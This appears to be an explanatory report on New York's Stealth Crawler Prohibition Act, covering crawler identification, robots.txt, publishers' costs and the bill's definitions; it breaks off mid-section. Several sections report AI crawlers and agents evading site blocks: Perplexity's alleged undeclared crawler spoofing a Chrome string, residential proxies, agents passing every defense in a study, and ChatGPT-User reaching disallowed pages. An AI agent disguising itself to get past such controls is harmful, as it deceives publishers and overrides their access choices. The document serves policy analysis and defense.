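# The New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act

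## How crawlers identify themselves, and what New York passed

In June 2026 the New York State legislature passed the New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act (S9934A in the Senate, A11292 in the Assembly). The bill would require crawlers, or software that collects pages, to disclose who runs them and what the content is for when they visit news websites. It would also penalize people and companies whose undisclosed crawlers harm a news site. The state's newspaper publishers and broadcasters lobbied for the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026). David Donovan, who heads the broadcasters' association, said some bots on news sites announce their presence, "while many do not."

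A crawler, also called a "bot", "spider" or "scraper", is software that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links or working through a list of addresses. The bill's definition is wider and includes any software that accesses a website. In ordinary use, a stealth crawler is one that hides who runs it, but in the bill it means a crawler that does not make the disclosures the bill would require.

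### One request, from the crawler to the log

A crawler gets a news page in much the same way as a reader's browser. It connects to the newspaper's server, the computer that holds the site, and sends a text message called a request. The request contains the page's location on the site and a few labelled lines of other information. One of these lines is the user-agent string, in which the software identifies itself. If the request succeeds, the server returns the code 200, meaning "OK", and then the page. Instead of displaying the page as a browser would, the crawler stores the text or passes it to another program, then moves on to the next address.

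The server also receives an IP address, the number that tells the network where to deliver the page. An operator (the person or business that runs the crawler) can't make one up, because the page would then go somewhere else. But the operator can send the request through another machine, so that the server receives that machine's address instead. Even if the operator doesn't do this, a publisher can usually trace the address only to a cloud company or an internet provider, and no one but that company knows which customer was using it.

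The user-agent string has no such tie to the network. It is free text, and the operator decides what goes in it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the strings that its crawlers send. The one for GPTBot, which collects pages that may go into training its AI models, begins like this:

```
Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4;
```

After that come a plus sign and the web address of a page about the crawler.

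Most of the string is left over from browser history. "Mozilla" was Netscape's name for its browser in the 1990s. Some sites sent their better pages only to browsers that identified themselves as Mozilla, so rival browsers added the name to their own strings. "AppleWebKit/537.36" is the name and version of a browser engine, the part of a browser that turns code into a visible page, and "KHTML" and "Gecko" are two other engines. Browsers still send these names for compatibility. The word "compatible" is another old convention, common in crawlers' strings. The useful part is "GPTBot/1.4", which gives the product's name and version. OpenAI listed version 1.3 in May 2026 and 1.4 by July. The company's name appears only in the web address at the end.

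OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, sends a longer string that matches that of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac except for the last few items. If OpenAI removed those items, a publisher looking only at the string could not tell the crawler from a reader.

Once the server has returned the page, it adds a line to its log, a running file of requests. In one common format, a visit from GPTBot would look roughly like this (the IP address, time and page are invented, and the string is shortened):

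```
203.0.113.7 - - [05/Jun/2026:14:02:11 +0000] "GET /news/budget-vote HTTP/1.1" 200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 ... GPTBot/1.4; ..."
```

From left to right, the line has the IP address, two empty fields, the time, the request, the status code 200, the size of the response in bytes, the page the visitor came from (empty here) and the user-agent string. A publisher who wants to know who took an article has to start from lines like this, which don't record what the operator wanted it for.

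Anyone can put "GPTBot" in a request, so a careful publisher checks the name against the IP address. OpenAI publishes lists of the addresses its crawlers use. In August 2026 the GPTBot list had 21 blocks of addresses, most of them in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A request that uses GPTBot's name from any other address is probably a forgery. The check can't detect a crawler that sends a plain browser string, because the request contains no crawler name to check.

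### Why software fetches news pages

Search indexing is the oldest large-scale use of crawlers. The crawler copies a news site's pages into an index, and the search engine picks its results from that index. In return, the site gets readers when people click on those results.

When a crawler collects a page for training, the page becomes part of the text from which an AI model learns, and nobody has to visit the site afterwards. The company that fetches the page doesn't have to be the one that trains on it. CCBot, for example, gathers pages for Common Crawl, which specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* describes as the dataset behind many open models.

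A chatbot may also fetch a page when a user asks a question, to use in its answer. The industry calls this grounding or retrieval. It is similar to search, except that the user may get what they need from the answer and never open the article. An AI agent opens pages while carrying out a task for someone, much as the person would.

Other scraping has little to do with selling an AI product. Archivists keep dated copies of pages, and researchers and reporters collect them in bulk to study them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has long defended scraping on these grounds. In 2023 EFF called scraping "a tool for research, journalism, and archivers" and argued that collecting pages to train AI was lawful too.

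Some AI companies run a separate crawler for each purpose. The table is based on the *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | none listed |
| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | PerplexityBot |
| A user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perplexity-User |

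A crawler's name is only a rough guide to how a company will use the pages it fetches. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both training and search. The programmer Simon Willison complained in July 2026 that Google uses one crawler name for its search index and for training its models, and that Microsoft apparently does the same. A publisher who finds Google's crawler in the log can't tell from the name whether the page will be used for search, training or both.

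### robots.txt

Publishers who want to admit some of these crawlers and refuse others mostly begin with robots.txt, a text file at a fixed location on the site. It lists crawlers by name and states which parts of the site each may fetch. A news site that wanted to appear in ChatGPT's search results but stay out of OpenAI's training data could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
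Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

The slash stands for the whole site, and the asterisk covers every crawler without its own entry. A cooperative crawler fetches this file first, finds the entry for its name and skips whatever that entry disallows.

The crawler has to apply the file's rules itself. Unless the publisher has separately set up a block, the server will return a forbidden page just as it would a permitted one. The file therefore works only if the crawler identifies itself truthfully and its operator chooses to comply. A publisher can't write a rule for a crawler it has never heard of, or use the log to check whether a disguised crawler followed the rules. specification.website calls compliance "honour-based" and expects unidentified scrapers to ignore the file.

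OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all publicly stated that their bots will honor robots.txt, according to a 2025 conference paper by Cui, Zha and colleagues. But OpenAI warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person triggers its fetches, and Google's equivalents ignore the file altogether, according to No Hacks, a website that sorts AI crawlers by type.

News publishers use robots.txt to set rules for AI crawlers far more than most sites do. According to specification.website, about 13% of 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had such rules. *robots.txt as strategic intent*, by the consultancy FT Strategies, reports that 60 of 70 large publishers restricted at least one AI crawler. Of the 70, 39 completely blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI uses for training, but only 16 completely blocked OAI-SearchBot, which it uses for search. So quite a few publishers object to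 training but still want to appear in AI search, and they can make that choice only because OpenAI gives the two crawlers different names.

A site that blocks Google's crawler to keep its articles out of training also drops out of Google Search, as Willison pointed out. Google offers a partial option, a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended, which lets a site opt out of training for future Gemini models without affecting Search. But Google-Extended is not a separate crawler, so it never appears in server logs. Google's crawler fetches the same pages whether or not the entry is there, and the publisher has to trust Google not to train on them.

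Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt, according to November 2026 figures from the firm ScalePost reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The low share is weak evidence that the crawlers ignored the file, because a crawler can fetch it once and rely on that copy for a while. It also amounts to about 1.5 million fetches, an average of up to about 1,000 a day for each property. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers then followed the rules.

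To stop crawlers that ignore robots.txt, publishers need to block their requests. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested blockers run by reverse proxies, services that sit between a website and its visitors. These gave stronger protection than robots.txt but had limits of their own. A blocker still has to detect which visitors are crawlers, and that is much easier when crawlers identify themselves.

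The AI companies' latest offer does not solve this problem. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft proposes a single robots.txt entry by which a site could refuse AI training by every participating company at once. Microsoft has promised to honor the entry from 1 February 2027, Google aims for early 2027, OpenAI has said "in the coming months", and Anthropic has begun to implement it. Meta has made no commitment. The entry covers only what a company does with a page it already has, so a training crawler that respects it still fetches the page, as Sasson pointed out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026). Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, called the proposal "window dressing". According to Abu-Fadel,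 Bannister objected that the companies had not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers. That seems the more serious complaint, because a scraper for hire that sends a browser's string has not promised to honor the entry.

A related draft, Illyes and Thomson's *AI Preference Attachment* (2026), would let a server attach a line to each page it returns, marking the page as not for AI training. Like robots.txt and the shared entry, this line passes information from the site to the crawler. New York's bill would put a duty on the crawler's operator.

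### What the bill would do

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), the text both houses passed, would require a crawler to disclose its identity and purpose before or when it accesses a covered news source, meaning a news outlet that meets four conditions. The crawler would have to identify itself in an accurate user-agent string that gives the software's name and version and the company behind it. It would also have to disclose every use to which the content could be put, in a form the publisher can access. The bill would forbid an operator to deploy a stealth crawler in a way that would damage, impair or burden a news source's operation or otherwise cause it economic harm; failing to disclose would not be a violation by itself. The state attorney general could ask a court to stop the conduct and seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day for each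 violation. Publishers could not sue under the bill, but before filing any lawsuit they could obtain a subpoena ordering an internet provider or similar company to identify a suspected violator. The Senate passed the bill on 2 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *S 9934*, and the Assembly followed on 5 June. On 13 October it was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, according to *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) by Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg, three lawyers at the firm ZwillGen.

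## What stealth crawlers do, how common they are and what they cost news sites

News sites recognize crawlers mostly by the user-agent string and the IP address. An operator who wants to stay hidden can change either one or pay another company to fetch the pages.

### How a crawler passes as something else

The simplest disguise is a browser's user-agent string. Bots use Chrome's most often, as Ticong reported in *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (2026).

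Other crawlers use the name of a well-known crawler. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, is a common choice because few publishers want to block it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, looked for impostors in the logs of 36 websites run by their university. Of 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name, 33 came from outside Google's network. For the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu, the count was 381 of 15,132. The real shares may be higher, because the university's systems block many suspected impostors before they reach the logs.

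Operators can also switch to another address when a publisher blocks one that has requested thousands of pages. Addresses rented from a cloud company are fairly easy to spot, since few readers browse from a data center. Residential proxies are harder to deal with because they pass the crawler's requests through home internet connections. The requests then come from a household's address, and a publisher that blocks it may turn away a subscriber. Lindsay Van Kirk of the magazine publisher People Inc. said at an industry event in May that most unauthorized scrapers of its content use residential proxies as a last resort, according to Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?*.

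An AI company can also buy the content from a third-party scraper, a business that collects pages and sells them. The AI company then never appears in the publisher's log. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access, keeps an index of these vendors and says many of them don't follow robots.txt by default (TollBit, 2026). The media consultant Matthew Scott Goldstein has put the third-party scraping market at $1 billion, using data from the company Mordor, as Tobitt reported in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (2026). Danielle Coffey, who heads the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, told Digiday she had seen data suggesting a multi-billion-dollar market. As reported, neither figure separates news from other data scrapers collect, such as prices, or hidden scraping from open scraping.

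Some software looks like a human reader without disguising itself. Claude for Chrome, an AI agent from Anthropic, runs in the user's browser on the user's computer, so the browser string and home IP address are real. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) describes the same effect with Perplexity's browser, Comet, which appears in site logs as Chrome and loads the ads on the page.

### What a site can still detect

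A site can check more than a visitor's user-agent string and IP address. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The list varies by program, so the site can detect a script that identifies itself as Chrome but sends another program's list. The site can also put code in the page that reads the visitor's fonts, screen size and browser settings, and look for combinations that a real browser wouldn't have. Specialists call this fingerprinting. Or the site can set a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA or a calculation that the visitor's computer has to finish before the page loads.

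*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tools, from simple scrapers to six AI agents that operate a browser, on nine test sites with different protections. The robots.txt file and user-agent blocking stopped only one tool, a scraper that obeys robots.txt unless its user changes the setting. Two of the AI agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defense when they ran on a 2025 model from Anthropic.

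But the researchers could still distinguish all six agents from people and from one another by combining connection and browser fingerprints. The "stealth" modes that some tools offer often made them easier to spot, because they made the browser's settings inconsistent with one another. IP addresses were less useful, since two commercial agents arrived through 34 and 35 different networks, mostly residential proxies, and a reputation service recognized only 1 or 2% of those visits as coming from a hosting company.

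In one respect, detecting crawlers was easier in the test than it is for a newspaper. The human visits came from just two of the researchers' own computers, while a newspaper has to tell crawlers apart from readers on thousands of unusual phones, old browsers and office networks. A fingerprint can at best identify the scraping tool, not which company is running it or what the company wants the article for, both of which New York's bill would make operators disclose.

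### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known accusation of hidden crawling against a named AI company is in Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). Perplexity runs a search engine that answers questions with AI. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they banned its two crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules.

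To check, Cloudflare bought several new domains and put content on them. No search engine had indexed the sites and nothing public linked to them. Each site had a robots.txt file that banned all crawlers and a firewall that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Cloudflare's staff then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content.

Cloudflare saw requests with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the addresses and networks changed when the site blocked them. Cloudflare estimated that this hidden crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler. When Cloudflare blocked the hidden crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. In the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User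 read the robots.txt file and stopped, and no disguised crawler followed.

Perplexity (2025) replied that the 20 to 25 million requests came from users' questions and were not scraping. It argued that the 3 to 6 million were mostly other companies' traffic from BrowserBase, a service that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, for "highly specialized tasks". It also accused Cloudflare of hiding its method and wanting publicity. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes Perplexity as writing that Cloudflare's systems couldn't distinguish AI assistants from real threats.

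Perplexity's reply seriously challenges Cloudflare's numbers. Cloudflare identified the hidden crawler with machine learning and network signals that it didn't publish, so nobody outside can check whether it mistook the traffic of other BrowserBase customers for Perplexity's. If Perplexity is right, the hidden traffic was smaller than Cloudflare reported by a factor of at least 65. The reply is a much weaker challenge to Cloudflare's test. Perplexity described the content of sites that had blocked its declared crawlers and that no search engine had indexed, so something fetched those pages for it under another name. A rented browser would explain this, but a publisher would be no better able to recognize a rented browser than a hidden crawler.

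Cloudflare sells bot protection, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the hidden crawler to the AI bots it blocks for customers, including those on its free plan.

### Bot traffic, AI crawling and hidden crawling

Supporters of the bill often cite a much larger number, which covers all automated traffic. When the bill was introduced, the News/Media Alliance wrote that "bot traffic on the internet now outnumbers human traffic". That is roughly right, but most bot traffic has nothing to do with AI or news.

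Bots made up 53% of web traffic in 2025, according to a report by the security company Thales that Ticong summarized. Thales classed 40% of all traffic as "bad bots". Cloudflare's data also showed that bots made up more than half of traffic by the summer of 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that this wouldn't happen until the end of 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) has the most detailed breakdown. Fastly, which delivers and protects websites, counted requests to its customers' sites and apps in January 2026. Bots made 49% of the requests, and Fastly classed 99% of the bot requests as unwanted. An earlier Fastly report had put bots at 29% of traffic. The increase may partly reflect a change in what Fastly counted or in who its customers were.

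Fastly keeps a list of bots it considers legitimate, such as search crawlers and monitoring services, and classes nearly all others as "unwanted". Its summary calls them "unwanted or unverifiable". They include crawlers with false names, but also programs that try stolen passwords, scanners that look for security holes, competitors' price checkers and ordinary scripts that Fastly can't verify. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show how many of these bots collect articles or how many pretend to be something else.

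Publishers had 14% more human traffic than Fastly's customers overall, 22% less unwanted bot traffic and almost seven times as much wanted bot traffic. Applied to the overall figures, those differences work out at about 58% people, 37% unwanted bots and 5% wanted bots. So people probably still outnumber bots on a typical publisher's site, and about nine in ten bot requests there are unwanted, compared with 99 in 100 across all customers.

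Identifiable AI crawling is a small part of this traffic. AI bots made up only 8% of Fastly's wanted bot traffic, or less than a tenth of one percent of all requests. Fastly left general search crawlers out of the AI group, even though some of them also collect training data. Digiday reported a higher figure from TollBit, which counts visits to the publishers in its network. TollBit found one AI visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 50 in the second quarter. Fastly's requests and TollBit's visits aren't directly comparable, because a reader who opens one page sets off dozens of requests for images and scripts, while a simple crawler may make only one.

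The security firm HUMAN Security found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025 and that traffic from AI scrapers grew by 597%, according to Digiday. Fortune reported that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851%, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) points out that it was still a tiny share of the total. Growth rates this high are mostly due to the small amount of traffic at the start.

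No one has a good measure of hidden crawling. Kim and colleagues studied logs containing 19,250 different user-agent strings, of which only 405 belonged to known bots. The rest came from people and from software that didn't identify itself, and the researchers had no reliable way to separate the two. Cloudflare's estimate for Perplexity is one of the few attempts to measure a single hidden crawler's activity, and Perplexity disputes it.

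Most of these numbers come from companies that profit when publishers worry about bots. Cloudflare, Fastly, Thales and HUMAN Security all sell bot protection. TollBit, a Fastly business partner, sells publishers a paywall for bots. The counts may still be accurate, but the companies decide which bots to label "unwanted" or "bad", and those labels help them sell their products.

### Whether named crawlers obey robots.txt

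University researchers have had more success measuring how often crawlers that identify themselves follow the rules. Liu and colleagues observed seven AI crawlers on test sites and found that six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, and its operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise.

In early 2025, Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment, testing four versions of robots.txt on one busy university site for two weeks each. The first was almost completely open, the second specified a 30-second delay between pages, the third barred crawlers from most of the site and the fourth barred them from all of it. Eight search-related crawlers were exempt from the two bans. Average compliance across bot types was 62% with the delay, 31% with the partial ban and 26% with the full ban.

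The table has results for the full ban. The score is the share of a crawler's requests that were for robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to fetch.

| Name in the request | Operator | Promised to obey | Compliance with the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | yes | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | yes | 100% |
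| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | no | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | no | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome | various | unknown | 1% |

HeadlessChrome is the default name for Chrome when it runs without a window. It is a common scraping tool that anyone can use. The results are less clear-cut than the table suggests, because under the partial ban ChatGPT-User complied only 13% of the time and GPTBot 31%, and the experiment doesn't explain why. It also covers only one site, which isn't a news site.

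Commercial data from news sites show AI bots ignoring robots.txt more often. TollBit found that 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, about four times the share it had found earlier. According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached disallowed pages. ChatGPT-User reached them on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it.

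ChatGPT-User had a perfect score in early 2025 but not in 2026, probably because OpenAI changed its policy. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, PPC Land reported. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised, so requests that OpenAI's new policy allows still count as violations.

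ChatGPT-User is not a hidden crawler, because the publisher can see its name in the log and block it at the server. Statistics about robots.txt mostly measure crawlers that ignore the file under their own names, which is a different problem from crawlers that identify themselves as Chrome.

### What publishers say it costs

The trade groups behind the bill describe the burden in general terms. Local newspapers and broadcasters are "often overwhelmed by millions of bot hits each day", according to the News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation*. Publishers and the companies that serve them name five kinds of cost.

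The first cost to news sites is bandwidth and server capacity. Large sites keep copies of their popular pages in a cache on a delivery network's servers, and serving a page from there is cheap. A request for an old or obscure page usually has to go back to the publisher's own server, which costs more. A newspaper with decades of articles online has many such pages. Crawlers often go through a site regardless of what is popular, so they are more likely than readers to request the expensive pages. Fastly found that bots made 47% of the requests that could be served from the cache and 60% of those that went back to the original server.

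The second cost is defensive technology. Basic protection can be free, as with Cloudflare's block on AI bots, but it has gaps. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Cloudflare's free defenses let through simple scrapers that openly used their own names, apparently because the visits came from university addresses with a good reputation. Publishers who want finer control pay for it and for staff to run it.

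Hidden crawlers also distort audience figures. If a crawler that looks like Chrome loads a page and its ads, the publisher may count it as a reader and the advertiser may pay for showing an ad to a machine. Publishers can easily exclude declared crawlers from the count, so the disguise itself causes this problem.

Lost readers are probably publishers' largest worry, and the hardest to attribute to stealth crawlers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, estimated that traffic to news sites fell by about 13% after August 2024, compared with large retail sites. But Google had added AI summaries to its search results that May and changed its ranking system in August. When people read a summary and don't click, the publisher loses a visit whether or not the crawler used for the summary identified itself.

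The last cost is lost licensing income. A publisher can hardly bill a company it can't identify. Goldstein argues that licensing talks stall because publishers can't prove what a company took or how much, and that "Identification changes the negotiating table", according to Digiday. That seems plausible for companies that want a long-term relationship with publishers. But a scraper that exists to avoid paying may stop collecting from sites that demand a name, or keep hiding its identity.

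None of these complaints includes a dollar amount, and neither do the News/Media Alliance's statements on the bill. No publisher or trade group appears to have published an audited or itemized account of what hidden crawlers cost. People Inc. has given the most detail, with its count of blocked visits. The size of the harm therefore remains unclear, which matters because the bill would penalize hidden crawling only if it causes harm.

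### Blocking, charging and their limits

Publishers who don't trust robots.txt can refuse requests at the server, or have a company like Cloudflare do it. People Inc. used to block about 2,100 user-agent strings. After it decided to block all bots by default, the number passed 30,000, and the company now turns away tens of millions of scrapes a day, according to Digiday. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers and agents on pages with ads for sites that newly join its network, unless the owner changes the setting, according to PPC Land.

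Some publishers charge crawlers for access instead. When a crawler requests an article, the server responds with a payment request, and the operator can pay or go without the article. Fastly reports that AI content transactions through TollBit grew 32-fold in 2025 and that hundreds of publishers now receive payments, but it doesn't give the amounts.

Neither method works on a crawler that the site mistakes for a reader. A well-disguised crawler therefore gets articles that honest operators are blocked from or charged for. Van Kirk accepts that some crawlers will get through, but she aims to make scraping slower and more expensive, since a scraper that has to pay for home proxies on every page earns less from selling the content.

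Some sites refuse crawlers that identify themselves as AI, which gives operators a reason to hide. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 and changed only the user-agent string between requests. Of the sites that served Chrome, 21% refused ChatGPT-User, 26% refused GPTBot, about 6% refused an invented research bot and 0.5% refused Firefox. On a smaller set of sites, 61% of the refusals of AI names disappeared when the same program called itself Chrome.

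Identifying itself honestly hurts a large company's crawler less, though. Chen and colleagues used names that weren't theirs, from addresses that didn't match. They then asked Anthropic's real page fetcher to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it opened 77% of them. Many sites therefore reject crawlers whose identity they can't verify, rather than the AI company itself. A small operator without a well-known address list can't prove its identity that way, although signed requests under a proposed standard named Web Bot Auth might give it another way.

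Blocking crawlers may also reduce a publisher's readership. Zhao and Berman, of Rutgers and the Wharton School, compared newspapers that had banned AI crawlers in robots.txt with newspapers that hadn't yet. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, they estimated that a ban reduced a large publisher's monthly visits by 23.1%. In a panel of American households, which counts only human visits, the drop was 13.9%.

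The April 2026 revision reports a much smaller effect. It measures weekly traffic over the six weeks after a ban, using only data from before May 2024, when Google launched its AI summaries. It estimates a loss of about 7%. Three sources of traffic data give similar estimates, but only one estimate is clearly different from zero. The household panel, the best check on whether real readers left, is compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. The loss appears among the 50 largest publishers, is smaller and uncertain for the next 50, and disappears for those ranked 101 to 500. After about 20 weeks, it is no longer statistically significant for the main group.

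Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a publisher less often once it has banned their crawlers, so fewer people think of visiting its site. They didn't test this directly, and few readers came from chatbots at the time. There is little evidence that a ban reduces readership at the local newspapers that lobbied for New York's bill, most of which are far smaller than the publishers in the study's top group.

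## Which software, operators and news outlets the bill covers

The bill would protect the local papers and stations that lobbied for it, along with national newspapers, foreign broadcasters and possibly some one-person newsletters. Its coverage depends on seven definitions in section 1751. The most important are "crawler" (the software), "operator" (whoever would be liable) and "covered news source" (the outlet). The section also defines a "journalism provider" as the owner of one or more covered news sources, and a "service provider" as a company that carries internet traffic without changing it.

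### Crawler

The New York State Senate's text defines a crawler as software that scrapes, scans, indexes or retrieves a website or another source on the internet, or that "otherwise accesses" one. Its examples are an online crawler, spider, fetcher, client, bot, user agent, AI agent "or equivalent tool".

This definition doesn't require the software to be automatic, to be fast or to fetch more than one page. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, paraphrased it as "any automated tool" in a letter opposing the bill, but the word "automated" isn't in the text. The terms "client" and "user agent" are also very broad. A client is any program that requests something from a server, and a user agent is any program that acts for a person on the web, such as a browser.

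Read literally, the bill's definition of a crawler covers Chrome on a newspaper reader's laptop. Chrome would also count as a stealth crawler, because it doesn't disclose to the newspaper what the reader plans to do with the article. If the reader blocks ads, the newspaper loses a little money, which could count as economic harm.

The attorney general seems unlikely to sue a reader over this, and a court would probably find a way to reject the case. Courts generally avoid readings with absurd results, and most of the other examples in the list are automatic tools. A judge could also consider why the sponsor, Senator Michael Gianaris, wanted the bill. In his memo, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, he complains of tech companies that "free ride off of the hard work of dedicated journalists". Still, the legislature left the question to the courts when it could have excluded browsers with a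 single word.

The gap matters more for software between a browser and a bulk scraper. For example, when someone pastes a link to an article into a messaging app, the app fetches the page and shows a preview with its headline and picture. The app does this automatically, so it is a crawler even on a narrower reading. If it doesn't disclose its purpose, it is also a stealth crawler. Publishers have little reason to object, since the preview advertises the article for free, and the app would violate the bill only if it caused harm.

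The definition names AI agents, so it more clearly covers a chatbot's agent that fetches one article for one user. It is harder to determine who would be responsible for that agent.

### Operator

An operator can be an individual, a partnership or an "association, firm, or business entity". The term also covers the owners, members, subsidiaries and affiliates of any of these. The definition doesn't mention running software, but the prohibition applies to an operator who "deploys" a stealth crawler. The bill doesn't define "deploy".

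When a ChatGPT user asks about a news story, OpenAI's servers fetch the page, so OpenAI is the natural operator. It is less clear who operates Claude for Chrome, which runs in the user's own browser. Anthropic wrote the software, but one could just as well argue that the user deployed it. NetChoice's objection that the bill "does not account for agentic services acting at a customer's direction" is fair on this point. Both individuals and companies can be operators, so the attorney general could try to hold either one responsible, but the company is the more likely target, if only because it can pay.

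An AI company that buys articles from an independent scraper may fall outside the definition, because the scraper deploys the crawler and the AI company only pays for the results. The word "affiliate" would cover a scraper under the same ownership, but probably not a customer.

Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill does not expressly exempt non-profits. A non-profit corporation might still argue that it isn't a "firm" or a "business entity", especially since the bill lists corporations in its definition of "person" but not in that of "operator". That argument seems weak, because "association" is broad enough to include most non-profits and the people who run the crawler are individuals anyway.

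The bill does not make government bodies liable for crawling news sites. The New York State Senate's April version would have made any "person" liable, and the definition of that term includes governments and their agencies. The final version makes only operators liable, and its definition of "operator" leaves governments out. The Library of Congress could therefore archive news sites without risking liability under the bill, but the Internet Archive, a non-profit that does similar work, could be liable. The definition of "person" still affects who can be a journalism provider, so a government could own a news outlet that the bill protects.

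A private university such as Columbia is probably an operator. The State University of New York probably isn't, but its professors and students could still be liable as individuals. In an October 2026 experiment by Chen, Chen and Karray, a program visited popular sites under borrowed names. It would have been a stealth crawler on any covered news site in the sample, but the study would probably have been legal because a few requests would hardly burden a popular site.

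### Covered news source

A covered news source is the website "or any other relevant source" of a print, television, radio, network, cable, satellite or digital publication or service. "Other relevant source" is vague, but it presumably includes a newspaper's app or a station's podcast feed. The outlet has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It informs the public in a way comparable to what newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and other periodicals have traditionally done.
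2. It puts substantial "labor, skill, and money" into making and distributing content. This includes engaging people to produce original text, audio, photos, illustrations or video on subjects of interest or use to the public, through activities such as observation, recording events, interviews, research, testing and analysis.
3. It publishes or updates content at least monthly and has a process for corrections and clarifications.
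4. Its active audience in New York, whether viewers, listeners, users or subscribers, is at least 1,000 a month.

A national newspaper easily meets all four conditions. A trade magazine or a site that tests washing machines probably does too, because the second condition lists testing and covers any subject of "interest or use" to the public.

A foreign broadcaster such as the BBC would qualify, since the fourth condition is about where the audience lives. State-run broadcasters could also qualify, because a government can be a journalism provider and none of the conditions requires editorial independence. A propaganda channel with a corrections page and 1,000 viewers in New York could at least arguably qualify.

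The one-person newsletter is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a former newspaper reporter covers a town government and has 1,200 readers in New York. She meets the fourth condition if the 1,200 are active each month, and she can meet the third by publishing regularly and correcting mistakes that readers report, although the bill doesn't specify what counts as a process. Her reporting is clearly comparable to a newspaper's. She may not meet the second condition, which requires labor, skill *and* money, because she puts in a lot of labor and skill but perhaps spends only a few hundred dollars a year. She also does all the work herself, so she doesn't "engage" anyone. But the word "including" suggests that hiring people is only one way to meet the condition, so a court could still decide in her favor. A writer with the same audience who only comments on other outlets' stories would have a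 weaker claim.

A crawler's operator usually can't tell whether a small news outlet is covered. Publishers know roughly how many readers they have in New York, but outsiders usually don't, and the bill doesn't create a list of covered outlets. It also has no knowledge requirement, as NetChoice complained, so a company could face penalties for harming a site that it didn't know was covered. This is a real defect for small outlets but a minor one for large ones like The New York Times, which operators can easily recognize as newspapers. A public register would fix most of the problem, as would a standard line in robots.txt that outlets could use to declare themselves covered. Without either, a cautious operator would have to make the bill's disclosures for every site that might be a news outlet.

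### Whether the bill would catch useful crawlers

NetChoice sent its letter to Assembly leaders on 4 June, the day before the Assembly passed the bill. The letter listed useful tools that the definition of "crawler" would include: price comparison, search indexing, security scanning, link previews, accessibility services and archiving.

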